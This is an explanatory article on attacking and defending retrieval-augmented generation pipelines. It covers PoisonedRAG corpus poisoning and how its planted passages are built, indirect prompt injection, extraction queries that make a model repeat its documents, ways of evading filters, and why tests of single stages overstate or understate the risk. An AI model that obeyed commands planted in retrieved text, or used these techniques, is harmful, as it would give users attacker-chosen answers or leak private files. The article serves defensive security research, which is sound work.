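# Security evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation systems as whole pipelines

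## What is a retrieval-augmented generation pipeline, and where can it be attacked?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents when a question arrives, and a language model answers from them instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Search engines use RAG to summarize web results, and companies use it to answer questions from internal files. An operator can update the documents without retraining the model, and the system can cite its sources. But anyone who can add or edit documents gains some influence over the answers. How much influence depends on the RAG pipeline, the sequence of components that leads from the source documents to the final answer.

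### One question, six stages

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the pipeline into six stages. Suppose a system draws on Wikipedia and a user asks it "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the example question in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025).

The sources are the raw articles. During ingestion and indexing, before anyone asks a question, software cuts each article into chunks of perhaps a hundred words, and an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The stored chunks make up the corpus. When the question comes in, the retriever embeds it too and picks the k passages whose embeddings lie nearest, called the top-k. Some systems then rerank these passages, using a slower and more accurate model to reorder them. Context assembly filters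 the passages and formats them into a prompt with the question and the operator's instructions. The generator, which is the language model, reads the prompt and writes "Sam Altman". At the response stage, the answer goes to the user or to another program that acts on it. Xu and colleagues also include remediation in this stage, meaning tracing a bad answer back to the document behind it.

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, give a compact notation for the core of this. Write D for the corpus, q for the question, E for the embedding model and σ for a similarity score such as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Then

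R(q, D) = the k passages d in D with the highest σ(E(q), E(d))

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

where F is the generator, P the instructions and y the answer.

The score σ measures resemblance to the question, so a false passage can score as high as a true one. F has three separate inputs in the notation, but context assembly normally joins them into one text, and the model has to distinguish instructions from material that is only there to be read. The notation also leaves out ingestion, filtering and reranking, so a result about R and F alone may not hold for a system that has checks at those stages.

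### Where an attacker can act

Xu and colleagues count four attack surfaces: the corpus, the retrieval step, the assembled context, and the outputs.

Anyone who can edit a wiki page, host a website that a crawler visits, or upload a file to a company's document store can plant text in the corpus. That text stays there and can affect every later user who asks a related question. An attacker can also change which passages the retriever selects, either by adding words to the query or by tampering with the retriever during training so that a trigger phrase pulls up chosen passages. Tampering with training requires more access than editing a web page. Once planted text has been retrieved and added to the context, it can influence the generator, typically because it contains instructions. An attacker with an ordinary user account can also exploit the outputs without adding any text to the corpus,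 by asking questions and inferring from the answers what private documents it holds.

These surfaces overlap because a hidden instruction can reach the context only if someone first got it into a source. Xu and colleagues classify each attack by the first point at which the attacker acts, so they put a planted document that contains a command under the corpus. This rule is reasonable for sorting papers, but it matters to a tester that the same attack has to get past several stages. An experiment that begins with the hostile text already in the prompt assumes that the attack succeeded at all the earlier stages.

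The attacks also differ in method. In knowledge poisoning, the attacker plants passages with false or hostile content, which the generator takes as evidence. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text contains commands, which the model follows as if its user or operator had given them. It is called "indirect" because the user doesn't type the hostile instruction. Data extraction takes information out of the corpus. Tran and colleagues describe extraction queries with two parts, one that resembles the wanted documents so that the retriever fetches them, and one that tells the model to repeat what it was given. Membership inference is a weaker attack that only establishes whether a particular document is in the corpus, but even that can be a serious leak if the corpus is, say, a set of patient files.

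The attacker's objective is separate from the technique. Xu and colleagues use the classical division of computer security into integrity, availability and confidentiality. Integrity fails when the system gives or acts on content the attacker chose, availability when it refuses or fails to answer legitimate questions, and confidentiality when it reveals protected material. A planted false claim and a planted command can both cause an integrity failure by producing the same wrong answer. Planted text can also cause an availability failure by making the model refuse. Tran and colleagues instead sort attacks into accuracy, privacy and fairness. Their fairness category singles out biased answers about demographic groups, which the classical division would count as integrity failures.

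Some risks in a RAG system do not come from retrieval. A user can get any language model to break its rules, and any model can repeat text it memorised in training. Xu and colleagues therefore count a risk as one of RAG only if external knowledge carries the threat, opens an entry point that prompt-only use lacks, or makes the threat markedly more persistent or wider in reach. Corpus poisoning and the leaking of stored documents clearly qualify. Prompt injection is a borderline case because language models in general tend to follow instructions wherever they appear, but retrieval lets an attacker deliver those instructions without taking part in the conversation. Training a model to ignore such instructions helps once the text has arrived, but it does not protect against a false passage that contains no instruction or a retriever that somebody has tampered with.

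### PoisonedRAG

The best-known demonstration of knowledge poisoning is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Later researchers have reused its questions and planted passages so often that its design has shaped much of the evidence on RAG security.

The attacker picks a target question and a false answer to it, for instance that Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI, and adds a few passages to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the generator. In the black-box version, the attacker also has no access to the retriever. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters. Both versions assume the attacker knows the target question in advance.

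Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that each planted passage must meet. The retrieval condition requires the passage to be in the top-k results for the target question. The generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when the passage is its only context. These can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but doesn't support the false answer. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each passage from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where S gets the passage retrieved, I contains the false claim, and ⊕ joins the texts end to end.

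In the black-box version, S is the target question, word for word. No text resembles a question more than the question itself, so putting it in front of the claim makes the passage likely to be retrieved, even if the attacker knows nothing about the retriever. The paper's algorithm and the released code both work this way. This made the attack easy to run and reproduce, but it also made the passages easy to spot, since each one begins with the target question. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) later showed in *TriShieldRAG* that a filter that looks for the question can fail once an attacker leaves it out.

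For their main experiment, Zou and colleagues took 100 factual questions with short answers from Natural Questions, a benchmark with a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 generated a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers checked these answers by hand. They planted five passages per question, and the retriever selected five passages each time. Without an attack, the system answered 70% of the questions correctly.

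Their measure was the attack success rate (ASR), the share of target questions on which the attacker gets the intended outcome. For M target questions,

ASR = (number of questions whose answer contains the attacker's target answer) / M

With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the black-box and white-box attacks both reached 97%, even though the white-box attacker knows more about the system. The black-box attack reached 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, two other benchmarks.

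"Contains" is literal here, meaning that a program searches the answer for the target string. When Zou and colleagues read the answers themselves, the rate rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2 and fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4, so the string search introduced little error in their setting. It is less reliable with a defence in place because, as Dahal and Xiong (2026) point out in *Prevented is Not Protected*, it also counts answers that mention the false claim to reject it.

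The comparison with other kinds of planted text is more informative than the headline rate. All figures below are for Natural Questions with PaLM 2. The poison fraction is the share of the five retrieved passages that the attacker wrote.

| Content of the planted passages | Poison fraction | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Target question only | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
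| Characters tuned to the generator | 0% | 2% |
| Command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| False claim only | 48% | 69% |
| Target question followed by false claim (PoisonedRAG, black-box) | 96% | 97% |

The bare question almost never changes an answer, but someone who measured only retrieval would rank it as the most dangerous text in the table. The false claim alone succeeds on 69% of the questions, even though it fills only about half of the top five.

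In the table, the question prefix raises the ASR from 69% to 97% on this dataset. On HotpotQA it makes no visible difference, because the claim alone already took 99% of the retrieved places and succeeded every time. The prefix's value therefore depends on the corpus, and an attacker can sometimes evade a defence that relies on spotting it by leaving it out, without lowering the ASR.

The 2024 preprint of *PoisonedRAG* by Zou, Geng and colleagues finds that the attack succeeds less often once k, the number of passages retrieved, exceeds the number planted, because genuine passages then fill the remaining places. When five passages are retrieved, success rises with the number of planted ones among them and is very high when more than three are planted. Three changes to the pipeline reduced the attack success rate (ASR) but left it above 50%. On Natural Questions, the ASR was 87% when the question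 was reworded before retrieval, 77% with *Self-RAG*, in which the model judges for itself how to use what it retrieves, and 72% with an agent that searches in several steps. The agent reduced the ASR to 52% on MS-MARCO.

A later attack paper, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), argues that PoisonedRAG is effective only when its passages outnumber those with the correct answer among the results. The trend in the preprint broadly supports this. Planting five passages with k set to five is close to the best case for the attacker, since hardly any genuine evidence is retrieved alongside them.

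The 97% figure is best treated as a historical starting point. The study measured it with one retriever and one value of k, and its generators (PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna) are several generations old. Mohanty and colleagues measured 79% when they ran the same planted passages through an undefended pipeline with a different retriever and newer models.

### Testing a stage and testing the chain

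A stage-level test examines one component on inputs the experimenter supplies. For example, it might check whether a filter recognises hostile passages or whether a model obeys a command already in its prompt. An end-to-end test starts with the access an attacker would have and ends with the system's final answer or action. The poison fractions in the table are stage-level results for the retriever, and the ASRs beside them come from running retrieval and generation together.

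Papers often report results only for individual stages of the pipeline. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026), for example, presents a detector that caught every injected instruction in its tests, and leaves to future work whether poisoned guidance changes what the system produces. The detection result may be sound, but an operator can't tell from it how often users would receive a bad answer.

PoisonedRAG is not quite end to end by this definition, because Zou and colleagues placed finished passages directly in the corpus. The planted text never had to survive a Wikipedia editor, a crawler or the splitting of articles into chunks. PoisonedRAG cites a separate estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, which makes the assumption that text can be planted plausible but does not test the first two stages.

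What the attacker knew also matters in any test. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and adjusts to it. Mohanty and colleagues, drawing on older work in adversarial machine learning, add that the attack has to be tailored to the particular mechanism. Running a defence against a fixed set of existing attacks isn't an adaptive test, since the defence may stop all of them merely by being unusual. The tailoring can be simple. Their own attacker knew only that the filter looked for the verbatim question, and so left the question out. Xu and colleagues, reviewing work up to April 2026, found that researchers rarely report tests against an attacker who is aware of the defence.

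## Are defences studied stage by stage or as whole systems?

Defences are mostly studied stage by stage. A typical paper proposes a mechanism for one point in the pipeline and relies on an assumption about the attacker or the earlier stages. An operator who wants to reuse the mechanism needs to know whether that assumption holds in their system.

### Before retrieval

The earliest chance to stop a planted passage is when a document enters the corpus, where an admission check decides whether to accept it. The check can use provenance, a verifiable record of where the document came from and who changed it. Xu and colleagues describe two provenance-based systems. D-RAG keeps provenance and access control in a decentralised network instead of with a single operator, and Proof-Carrying Answers ties cryptographic records of origin to the path from evidence to answer.

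Both use a document's origin to judge whether to trust it. A signature can prove only which account wrote a page, not whether the page is true, so an attacker who has taken over a trusted account will pass the check. Tran and colleagues list some simpler measures, including RAGRank, which adds a source's authority to the retrieval score, and a method that strips hidden prompts out of web pages. An authority score should help against a newly created website, but probably not against a false edit to Wikipedia.

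Some planted text will get in anyway, so other researchers try to find it once it has changed an answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts from a user's report that an answer was wrong. It retrieves the top-k passages for the reported question and prompts a language model to judge whether each one pushes the reader towards the reported answer, regardless of whether the passage or the answer is true. RAGForensics sets aside the passages the model flags and keeps retrieving until it has found k unflagged ones. The operator can then delete the flagged passages.

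Zhang and colleagues tested the tracer on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, against both versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants commands. They planted five passages per target question, picked 50 questions per attack and dataset on which the attack had succeeded, and submitted these as if users had reported them. The tracer missed at most 3.2% of malicious passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless ones. The team also tried two adaptive attacks, one in which the planted text claimed to support the correct answer and one in which it contained the correct answer as a decoy. Against these, the tracer missed at most 4.7% of malicious passages.

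These results are good, but the method only works if someone notices that the answer is wrong, and a user who asked because they didn't know may well not. It also can't trace untargeted attacks, because the random errors they cause don't point to particular passages.

The instruction to ignore truth also means that an honest but outdated passage supporting the wrong answer would get the same label as a planted one. An attacker could presumably exploit this by reporting a correct answer as wrong, so that RAGForensics flags the genuine passages behind it. Zhang and colleagues assume that reports describe real errors. They do account for wrong answers that arise without planted passages, attributing an error to the model if it persists after the flagged passages are removed.

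### At retrieval

A filter at the retrieval stage has to judge passages without any report of a wrong answer. Many filters use perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, compute the score of a passage R as

f(R) = −(1/|R|) Σ log p(rᵢ | the words before rᵢ)

where |R| is the number of words and p is the probability that the language model gives to each word. Fluent text scores low and garbled text scores high.

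Filters that score a whole passage at once work badly. Zhang and colleagues tested one as a baseline, and on Natural Questions it missed every planted passage at both thresholds they tried. On HotpotQA, the stricter threshold caught all the white-box PoisonedRAG passages but also flagged 79.7% of the harmless ones.

Cheng and colleagues therefore cut each passage into two parts. Their defence, RAGuard, first retrieves more passages than the generator will read, so that genuine ones have a better chance of being among them. It then applies three tests to each passage:

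- Does the perplexity of the first part differ unusually from that of the second?
- Is the perplexity of either part unusually high?
- Is the passage unusually similar to the question?

"Unusually" means beyond a cut-off based on a random sample of the corpus, for example the most extreme 2.5%. RAGuard removes any passage that fails at least one test and gives the best k remaining passages to the generator.

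The tests suit PoisonedRAG's two-part passages. In the white-box version, the attacker tunes the first part word by word, which tends to make it less fluent than the second. Black-box passages start with the question verbatim, which the similarity test should catch. A fluent passage that makes the false claim without repeating the question gives all three tests less to detect, and Zou and colleagues found that the false claim alone often succeeds. Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard withstood two adaptive attacks they designed themselves.

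The tests can also remove harmless passages. The first test has a cut-off at both ends and the other two have one each, so at 2.5% per cut-off the three together can remove up to 10% of an ordinary sample. The retriever selects passages for their similarity to the question, so the similarity test may also flag a genuine passage that answers the question very directly.

Cheng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of attacked questions that the system still answers correctly with the filter in place. The bound applies when ρβ is below one half, where ρ is the fraction of poisoned texts in the corpus and β is the probability that a poisoned text passes all three tests. The bound rises with k. The proof assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of its passages are harmless, and that β is no larger than the product of the three tests' separate miss rates. This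 second assumption holds if the tests fail independently, but two of them use the same pair of perplexity scores.

The more serious problem is with ρ, because the theorem takes the share of poisoned texts in the whole corpus as the probability that a retrieved text is poisoned. This would be right if the retriever picked passages at random. In the main PoisonedRAG experiment, however, planted passages made up less than 0.02% of the corpus but filled nearly all of the top five retrieved passages. The guarantee therefore provides little assurance against an attack designed to get planted text retrieved.

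(The name needs some care. Xu and colleagues point out that an unrelated benchmark, built from misleading material that occurs naturally on the web, is also called RAGuard, and Tran and colleagues spell the name of Cheng's filter "RAGGuard". A result reported for "RAGuard" can thus belong to a different piece of work altogether.)

Other retrieval-stage defences compare the passages with one another. As Xu and colleagues describe them, TrustRAG clusters the retrieved passages to find those with weak support from the rest, and ReliabilityRAG looks for a majority of passages that are consistent with each other. These defences don't depend on whether a passage reads naturally, but they require the attacker's passages to be a minority, or at least to stand apart from the genuine ones. If most of the top five passages are planted, a search for a consistent majority will select the planted ones.

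### After retrieval

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which limits the influence of any one passage without trying to identify malicious ones. An ordinary RAG system joins all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a single malicious passage can affect how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a malicious passage can't corrupt the answers drawn from other passages.

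This makes it possible to calculate the worst case in advance. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, the model, the corpus and the question, and who can add up to k′ passages with any content at any rank. They call a defence τ-robust for a question if every response such an attacker can cause has a quality score of at least τ. For factual questions, the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of τ over a set of questions is the certified accuracy, the share of questions the system will answer correctly whatever the attacker writes.

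A multiple-choice question shows how the certificate works, because the system can answer it by taking a vote across the retrieved passages. Suppose the system retrieves five passages for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the attacker adds one, which pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage out of the top five. Of the four genuine passages left, three lead the model to "Sam Altman" and one, an old article, leads it to someone else. The attacker does best by giving the planted passage's vote to the runner-up, but Altman still wins three to two, so nothing the planted passage says can change the answer.

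In general, the result is safe if the winner's lead among the remaining genuine passages is larger than k′. The table shows four cases with five retrieved passages.

| Planted passages (k′) | Votes from the genuine passages that remain | Lead | Worst result for Altman | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altman 3, one other name 1 | 2 | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| 1 | Altman 2, two other names 1 each | 1 | 2 to 2 | No |
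| 2 | Altman 3 | 3 | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Altman 2, one other name 1 | 1 | 2 to 3 | No |

With three planted passages, only two genuine ones remain, so the lead can't exceed two and no certificate is possible. A certificate also requires the winning answer to be correct, so the question counts as zero if the genuine passages agree on a wrong answer.

Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Altman" and "The CEO is Sam Altman". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that occur in enough answers, and asks the model to write a final answer from the keywords alone. At the default settings, with ten usable answers, a keyword has to occur in at least two. A single malicious passage can therefore add a keyword to the final prompt only if one genuine answer already contains it. To certify a question, the researchers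 run the model on every combination of these borderline keywords and take the worst response. If there are more than 15 such keywords, they skip this test and record a zero.

A second version combines the answers as the model writes. At each step, the model reads each passage separately and assigns probabilities to the possible next words (strictly, tokens), and the method adds up each word's probabilities across the passages. No probability can exceed one, so a single passage can raise any word's total by at most one.

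Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on 100 questions from each dataset. Each question had ten passages from Google Search, with one malicious passage among them. RealtimeQA contains questions about current events. The ranges cover two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and both ways of combining open answers.

| Questions | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
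| RealtimeQA, open answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, open answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |

On multiple choice, the certificate covers most of the questions the system answers correctly. On open answers, it covers roughly half. For the other half, the researchers couldn't rule out a successful attack, though one may not exist. When they ran a poisoning attack and a prompt injection attack against the open-answer systems, accuracy stayed between 51% and 72%, well above the certified figures. The attack success rate was at most 15%, compared with up to 97% without the defence. Some of the gap between measured and certified accuracy may come from an overly cautious certificate, and some from attacks that were not the strongest possible, but the experiment can't show how much comes from each.

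The defence took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long per question as an ordinary system. It usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The largest loss on questions with short answers was seven percentage points, and putting three passages in each group instead of one removed that loss but weakened the guarantee.

All of this depends on useful, harmless passages outnumbering malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues note that a harmless passage contributes nothing if it doesn't answer the question, so the defence can't help when ten results include only two relevant passages and two planted ones. In their experiments, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. They argue that an attacker who targets web search will rarely control more than a few of the top results, because the search engine is trustworthy. That is plausible for a popular question, but less so for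 an obscure one with few relevant pages, or for a company's document store to which any employee can upload files.

Later work keeps a similar setting. In the default test of *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method with a provable way of combining passages, the system retrieves eight passages and one of them is planted (20%, rounded down). Fixing the share makes it easier to study how to combine answers, but it doesn't show how an operator would keep the attacker to one passage in eight. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest extending defences to the retrieval phase, so that fewer malicious passages reach RobustRAG.

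The experiments on RAGForensics, RAGuard and RobustRAG, like the PoisonedRAG study, leave out the sources and ingestion, so none of them runs the complete pipeline. Zhang and colleagues test RAGForensics starting with finished passages in the corpus, and mainly measure which ones the tracer finds. Cheng and colleagues start at the same point with RAGuard but also measure the accuracy of the final answers. For RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues put malicious passages straight into the search results and measure the answers. A defence that acts at one stage can therefore still be tested through to the final answer.

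### A count of the literature

Xu and colleagues provide the most detailed count of where attacks and defences act. They searched five scholarly databases for work that first appeared between May 2020 and April 2026, and required a term for RAG and a term for security in the title or abstract. The search returned 17,256 records, which fell to 8,262 after they merged duplicates. A language model from DeepSeek screened the abstracts and then the full texts, which left 552 eligible works. Experts chose 132 of these, and tracing citations added three more. Of the final 135 works, 64 mainly present attacks, 56 mainly present defences and 15 are evaluations.

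| Point at which the main attack or defence acts | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Assembled context and generation | 1 | 21 |
| Private content and access to it | 16 | 19 |
| Total | 64 | 56 |

Most of the defences in the second and third rows, including RobustRAG, deal with planted text after it has entered the corpus, so the 42 attacks in the first row face more than the four defences listed there. The classification also makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Xu and colleagues classify attacks by where they first act, so nearly every attack that uses planted text counts under the corpus, including several that hide commands in documents, and the third row contains only one attack.

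Even so, early defences do seem scarce. The same rule applies to defences, so a system with a substantial admission check followed by a filter should in principle count under the corpus. Four defences are counted there. Two of them, RAGForensics and a later method from the same group, are traceback methods, which are used only after a bad answer. Only the other two, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, concern admission or provenance. The true number is higher, since Tran and colleagues name at least four methods outside the 135 for cleaning, weighting or validating sources, but it would take many more to balance the table.

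Xu and colleagues also separate attacks on fixed targets from attacks with a broader aim. PoisonedRAG has a fixed target, because the attacker knows the question in advance. An attacker with a broader aim might want the system to disparage a company whatever users ask about it, or to extract as many unknown documents as possible. In the census, 31 of the 64 attacks fall in the broader class, but only two of the 56 defences and one of the 15 evaluations do. Both of those defences, DP-SynRAG and SEAL-Tag, protect private data, so by this count no defence against planted text mainly addresses attacks on unknown future questions.

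This label describes the threat that a paper addresses, which may be narrower than what its method could handle. RAGuard, for example, examines the passages for every question and doesn't need to know which questions the attacker is targeting. But evidence is missing on how well such filters work against broader threats. Tests on individual answers may not provide it, because an attacker can bias a thousand answers slightly without making any single one look wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure the effect over a whole distribution of questions.

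Xu and colleagues are also concerned that recent planted passages are fluent, easy to retrieve and similar to the rest of the corpus, while many defences still look for something abnormal. Tran and colleagues say that effective poisoning often makes the text less natural and so easier to notice. The two claims may apply to different attacks, since text optimised against a retriever often reads badly, whereas text from a language model doesn't have to. The perplexity baseline missed every planted passage on Natural Questions, which supports Xu and colleagues, at least for simple fluency checks.

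The counts may reflect mistakes by the model that did the screening. The experts selected works that added a distinct mechanism, setting or finding, so ten similar filters might appear as one or two entries, and the proportions among the 135 works may differ from those among the 552. Xu and colleagues describe the result as a qualitative synthesis and advise against reading the numbers as exact measurements of the field. The counts also exclude anything that appeared after April 2026.

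The census's main limit for studying whole systems is that it gives each paper one main label. A defence with controls at three stages is counted at only one of them, so the census understates multi-stage work. For example, Xu and colleagues describe SecureRAG as an architecture protected from end to end, but their table counts it among the 19 defences for private content. The headline figures therefore don't show how many defences span several stages, though someone could count the combinations using the secondary labels released with the data.

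Some of the labels are also open to dispute. Xu and colleagues place RAGuard and ReliabilityRAG at retrieval, while Tran and colleagues place both at generation. Either choice is defensible, because these methods act on passages after the retriever selects them and before the generator reads them. Moving both methods would change the middle rows of the table from 12 and 21 to 10 and 23, and leave the first row unchanged.

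### Surveys that cover the whole pipeline

Two other surveys from 2026 also follow the pipeline. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) analyse 152 papers and call their survey the "first end-to-end survey dedicated to the security of RAG systems", meaning that it covers the architecture, attacks, defences and benchmarks. They sort defences into input-side measures, such as access control, encrypted retrieval and filtering, and output-side measures, such as adding noise or removing sensitive data to prevent leaks.

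Tran and colleagues sort defences more finely, into retrieval, reranking, generation and traceback. This separates methods that move suspicious passages down the ranking from those that remove them, and makes tracing a bad answer a separate stage at the end of the pipeline. Xu and colleagues put traceback at the beginning, with the corpus, because the operator makes the repair there. Their scheme is the most useful of the three for finding gaps, since each group of defences corresponds to a group of attacks. The surveys agree on the broad pattern where their counts overlap. In the literature that Mu and colleagues collected, data poisoning attacks are the largest category at 28.4%, and general defence frameworks make up 14.9%.

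Whether Mu and colleagues' survey is the first depends on how "end-to-end" is defined. Each of the three surveys has a table comparing it with earlier ones, and in each table only the survey itself covers every column, but the columns differ between tables. Xu and colleagues credit several earlier surveys with a full view of the pipeline, and Tran and colleagues credit one from 2025 with covering attacks, defences and the pipeline together. Mu and colleagues' claim is reasonable if an end-to-end survey must also include benchmarks, but weaker if it only has to follow the pipeline from documents to answers.

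A survey that covers every stage of the pipeline can show that researchers have worked on each one, but it can't replace an end-to-end test of a working system. It could cite a strong defence for each stage even if no one had ever run two of them together.

Of the 15 evaluations in their census, Xu and colleagues single out Rag 'n Roll for testing complete applications instead of isolated components, and credit SafeRAG and OpenRAG-Soc with covering several stages or types of attack. They found no shared system for testing any attack against any defence, so each team that proposes a defence still chooses its own corpus, attacker and number of planted passages. Xu and colleagues propose a test protocol but provide no software to run it, and they report no new experiments.

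## Why can tests of single stages mislead about the whole system?

A planted passage changes an answer only if it gets through every stage between the corpus and the generator, so a tester who evaluates stages separately has to combine the results to assess the whole system. The obvious ways of combining them rely on assumptions that often fail.

### From stage rates to attack success

Take a question that an attacker has targeted. Write R for the event that the retriever selects the malicious passage, K for the event that the filter keeps it, C for the event that context assembly includes it in the prompt, and A for the event that the generator acts on it and gives the attacker's answer. Each event requires the one before it, so

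P(success) = P(R) × P(K | R) × P(C | R, K) × P(A | R, K, C)

The bar means "given", so P(K | R) is the filter's rate among passages that the retriever selected. The formula is exact even if the stages aren't independent, but it requires the tester to measure each rate only on the cases that got through all the earlier stages.

Here is an invented example with 100 attacked questions.

| Stage | Questions on which the attack is still alive | Stage rate |
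|---|---|---|
| Retriever selects the malicious passage | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Filter keeps it | 60 of 90 | 67% |
| Context assembly includes it in the prompt | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Generator gives the attacker's answer | 27 of 45 | 60% |

The product of the four rates is 27%, which is the attack success rate (ASR) for the whole system. Four teams that each tested one stage would report figures between 60% and 90%, each correct for its own stage. A team that put the passage straight into the prompt would report an ASR of 60%, more than twice the system's true rate.

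The gap between single-stage and whole-system results can be much larger in practice. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) breaks down attacks on an email agent by how far they got. The defence detected 49.66% of the submissions after retrieval. Another 46.80% got past the defence but didn't make the agent call a tool, and only 0.72% achieved everything the attacker wanted. Someone who tested the defence alone would count nearly half of these attacks as getting through.

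The requirement to use the same cases is easy to break. *ToxicRAG* (2026), an attack paper, counts a retrieval hit whenever any planted document is retrieved, even one written for a different question. The paper discloses this and measures attack success rate separately, but multiplying its retrieval rate by a generator's success rate could overstate the attack's effectiveness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies false memories planted in AI agents, avoids this problem in its main calculation by measuring retrieval only among successful injections, and use only among retrieved memories.

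*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how inaccurate it can be to predict a pipeline's attack success from a rate measured without retrieval. The researchers edited product descriptions to get the products recommended, in one attack by adding a fixed command. When they placed the edited description directly among the candidates, the reranker passed it to the generator in 65% of cases and the generator recommended the product in 41%. When they put it in the corpus and ran a keyword-based retriever, it reached the reranker in only 50.5% of cases. Multiplying 50.5% by 41% predicts a success rate of about 21%, but the measured rate was 12%. The reranker had passed just 31% of the retrieved descriptions to the generator, about half its rate in the test without retrieval. Presumably the edit had also changed where the description appeared in the list of candidates.

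### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Operators often stack filters, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three filters have miss rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If their errors are independent, the share of malicious passages that gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024, or 24 in every 1,000.

If the 200 passages that fool the first filter also fool the second and third, all 200 get through, more than eight times the 24 expected if the filters failed independently. The three separate miss rates are compatible with any joint rate from 0, when no passage fools all three filters, to 0.2. The joint rate can't be higher, because every passage has to get past the best filter.

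For two filters, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship. If p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the two filters' errors, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two filters have miss rates of 0.2 and 0.3 and their misses are independent (ρ = 0), the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.06. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 0.115, nearly twice as much. The correlation can't reach 1 when the miss rates differ. Its maximum here is about 0.76, which gives a joint miss rate of 0.2, the same as the better filter's own.

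Errors tend to correlate when filters look at the same features. For example, a fluent passage is likely to pass both of RAGuard's perplexity tests. Some passages may also be hard for any filter to recognise. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed layered design for government chatbots, multiplies its layers' estimated bypass rates to get a combined rate of 0.045%. It calls this an idealised best case and says that layers which all judge meaning tend to fail together. In tests of a different kind of AI defence, Yang (2026) found in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that two language models judging agent actions both missed almost five times as many cases as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict.

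The formula for two filters applies only when both see the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it doesn't apply when a tester optimises a separate attack against each defence. Both defences may then fail even though each would have caught the text that beat the other. Such a test also doesn't predict how the assembled chain will perform, because an attacker who knows about the whole chain will search for text that passes every layer, and one layer may change what the next one receives.

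### How one stage changes the next one's problem

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages, three of them malicious. A filter removes one malicious passage and four harmless ones. Two of the remaining five passages are malicious, so the filter has raised the malicious share from 30% to 40%, even though it caught part of the attack.

The poison fraction rises whenever the filter removes a larger share of the harmless passages than of the malicious ones. Here it removed 57% of the harmless passages and 33% of the malicious ones, which is worse than deleting passages at random. A filter that doesn't do this on average could still do it on the attacked questions, for instance if the planted passages are fluent and directly relevant while the genuine ones are old or badly formatted. A test won't reveal the problem if it reports only the miss rate, or if it measures the false-positive rate on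 ordinary text instead of on retrieved passages.

The harm from this filter depends on the next stage. If the system takes a vote across passages, the harmless passages' lead shrinks from seven against three to three against two, and the vote ties if just one harmless passage doesn't answer the question. If context assembly instead refills the five empty places with harmless passages from further down the ranking, the filter helps, because the poison fraction falls from the original 30% to 20%.

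A lower poison fraction isn't always safe. *InceptionRAG* (2026) spreads an attack's signal over several harmless-looking passages and reports consistently high attack success rates with only two malicious passages in a window of ten. Retrieval success is also an incomplete measure. In *Vis-Poison* (2026), the retriever returned the attack's altered images for roughly 57–88% of targets, but the attack changed the final answer in only about 40–65% of cases.

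### Safe models and safe documents

The bad answers described so far all required a malicious passage. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found that a RAG system can also produce unsafe answers when its documents are harmless and its model, used without retrieval, refuses almost all harmful questions. In their main experiment, no attacker tampers with the corpus, and a user only asks for something the system should refuse.

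Researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. For the RAG tests, a keyword-based retriever (BM25) selected five paragraphs per question from English Wikipedia, split into about 20 million paragraphs. Each model answered once without documents, once with an instruction to use only the documents, and once with permission to use its own knowledge as well. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled the answers.

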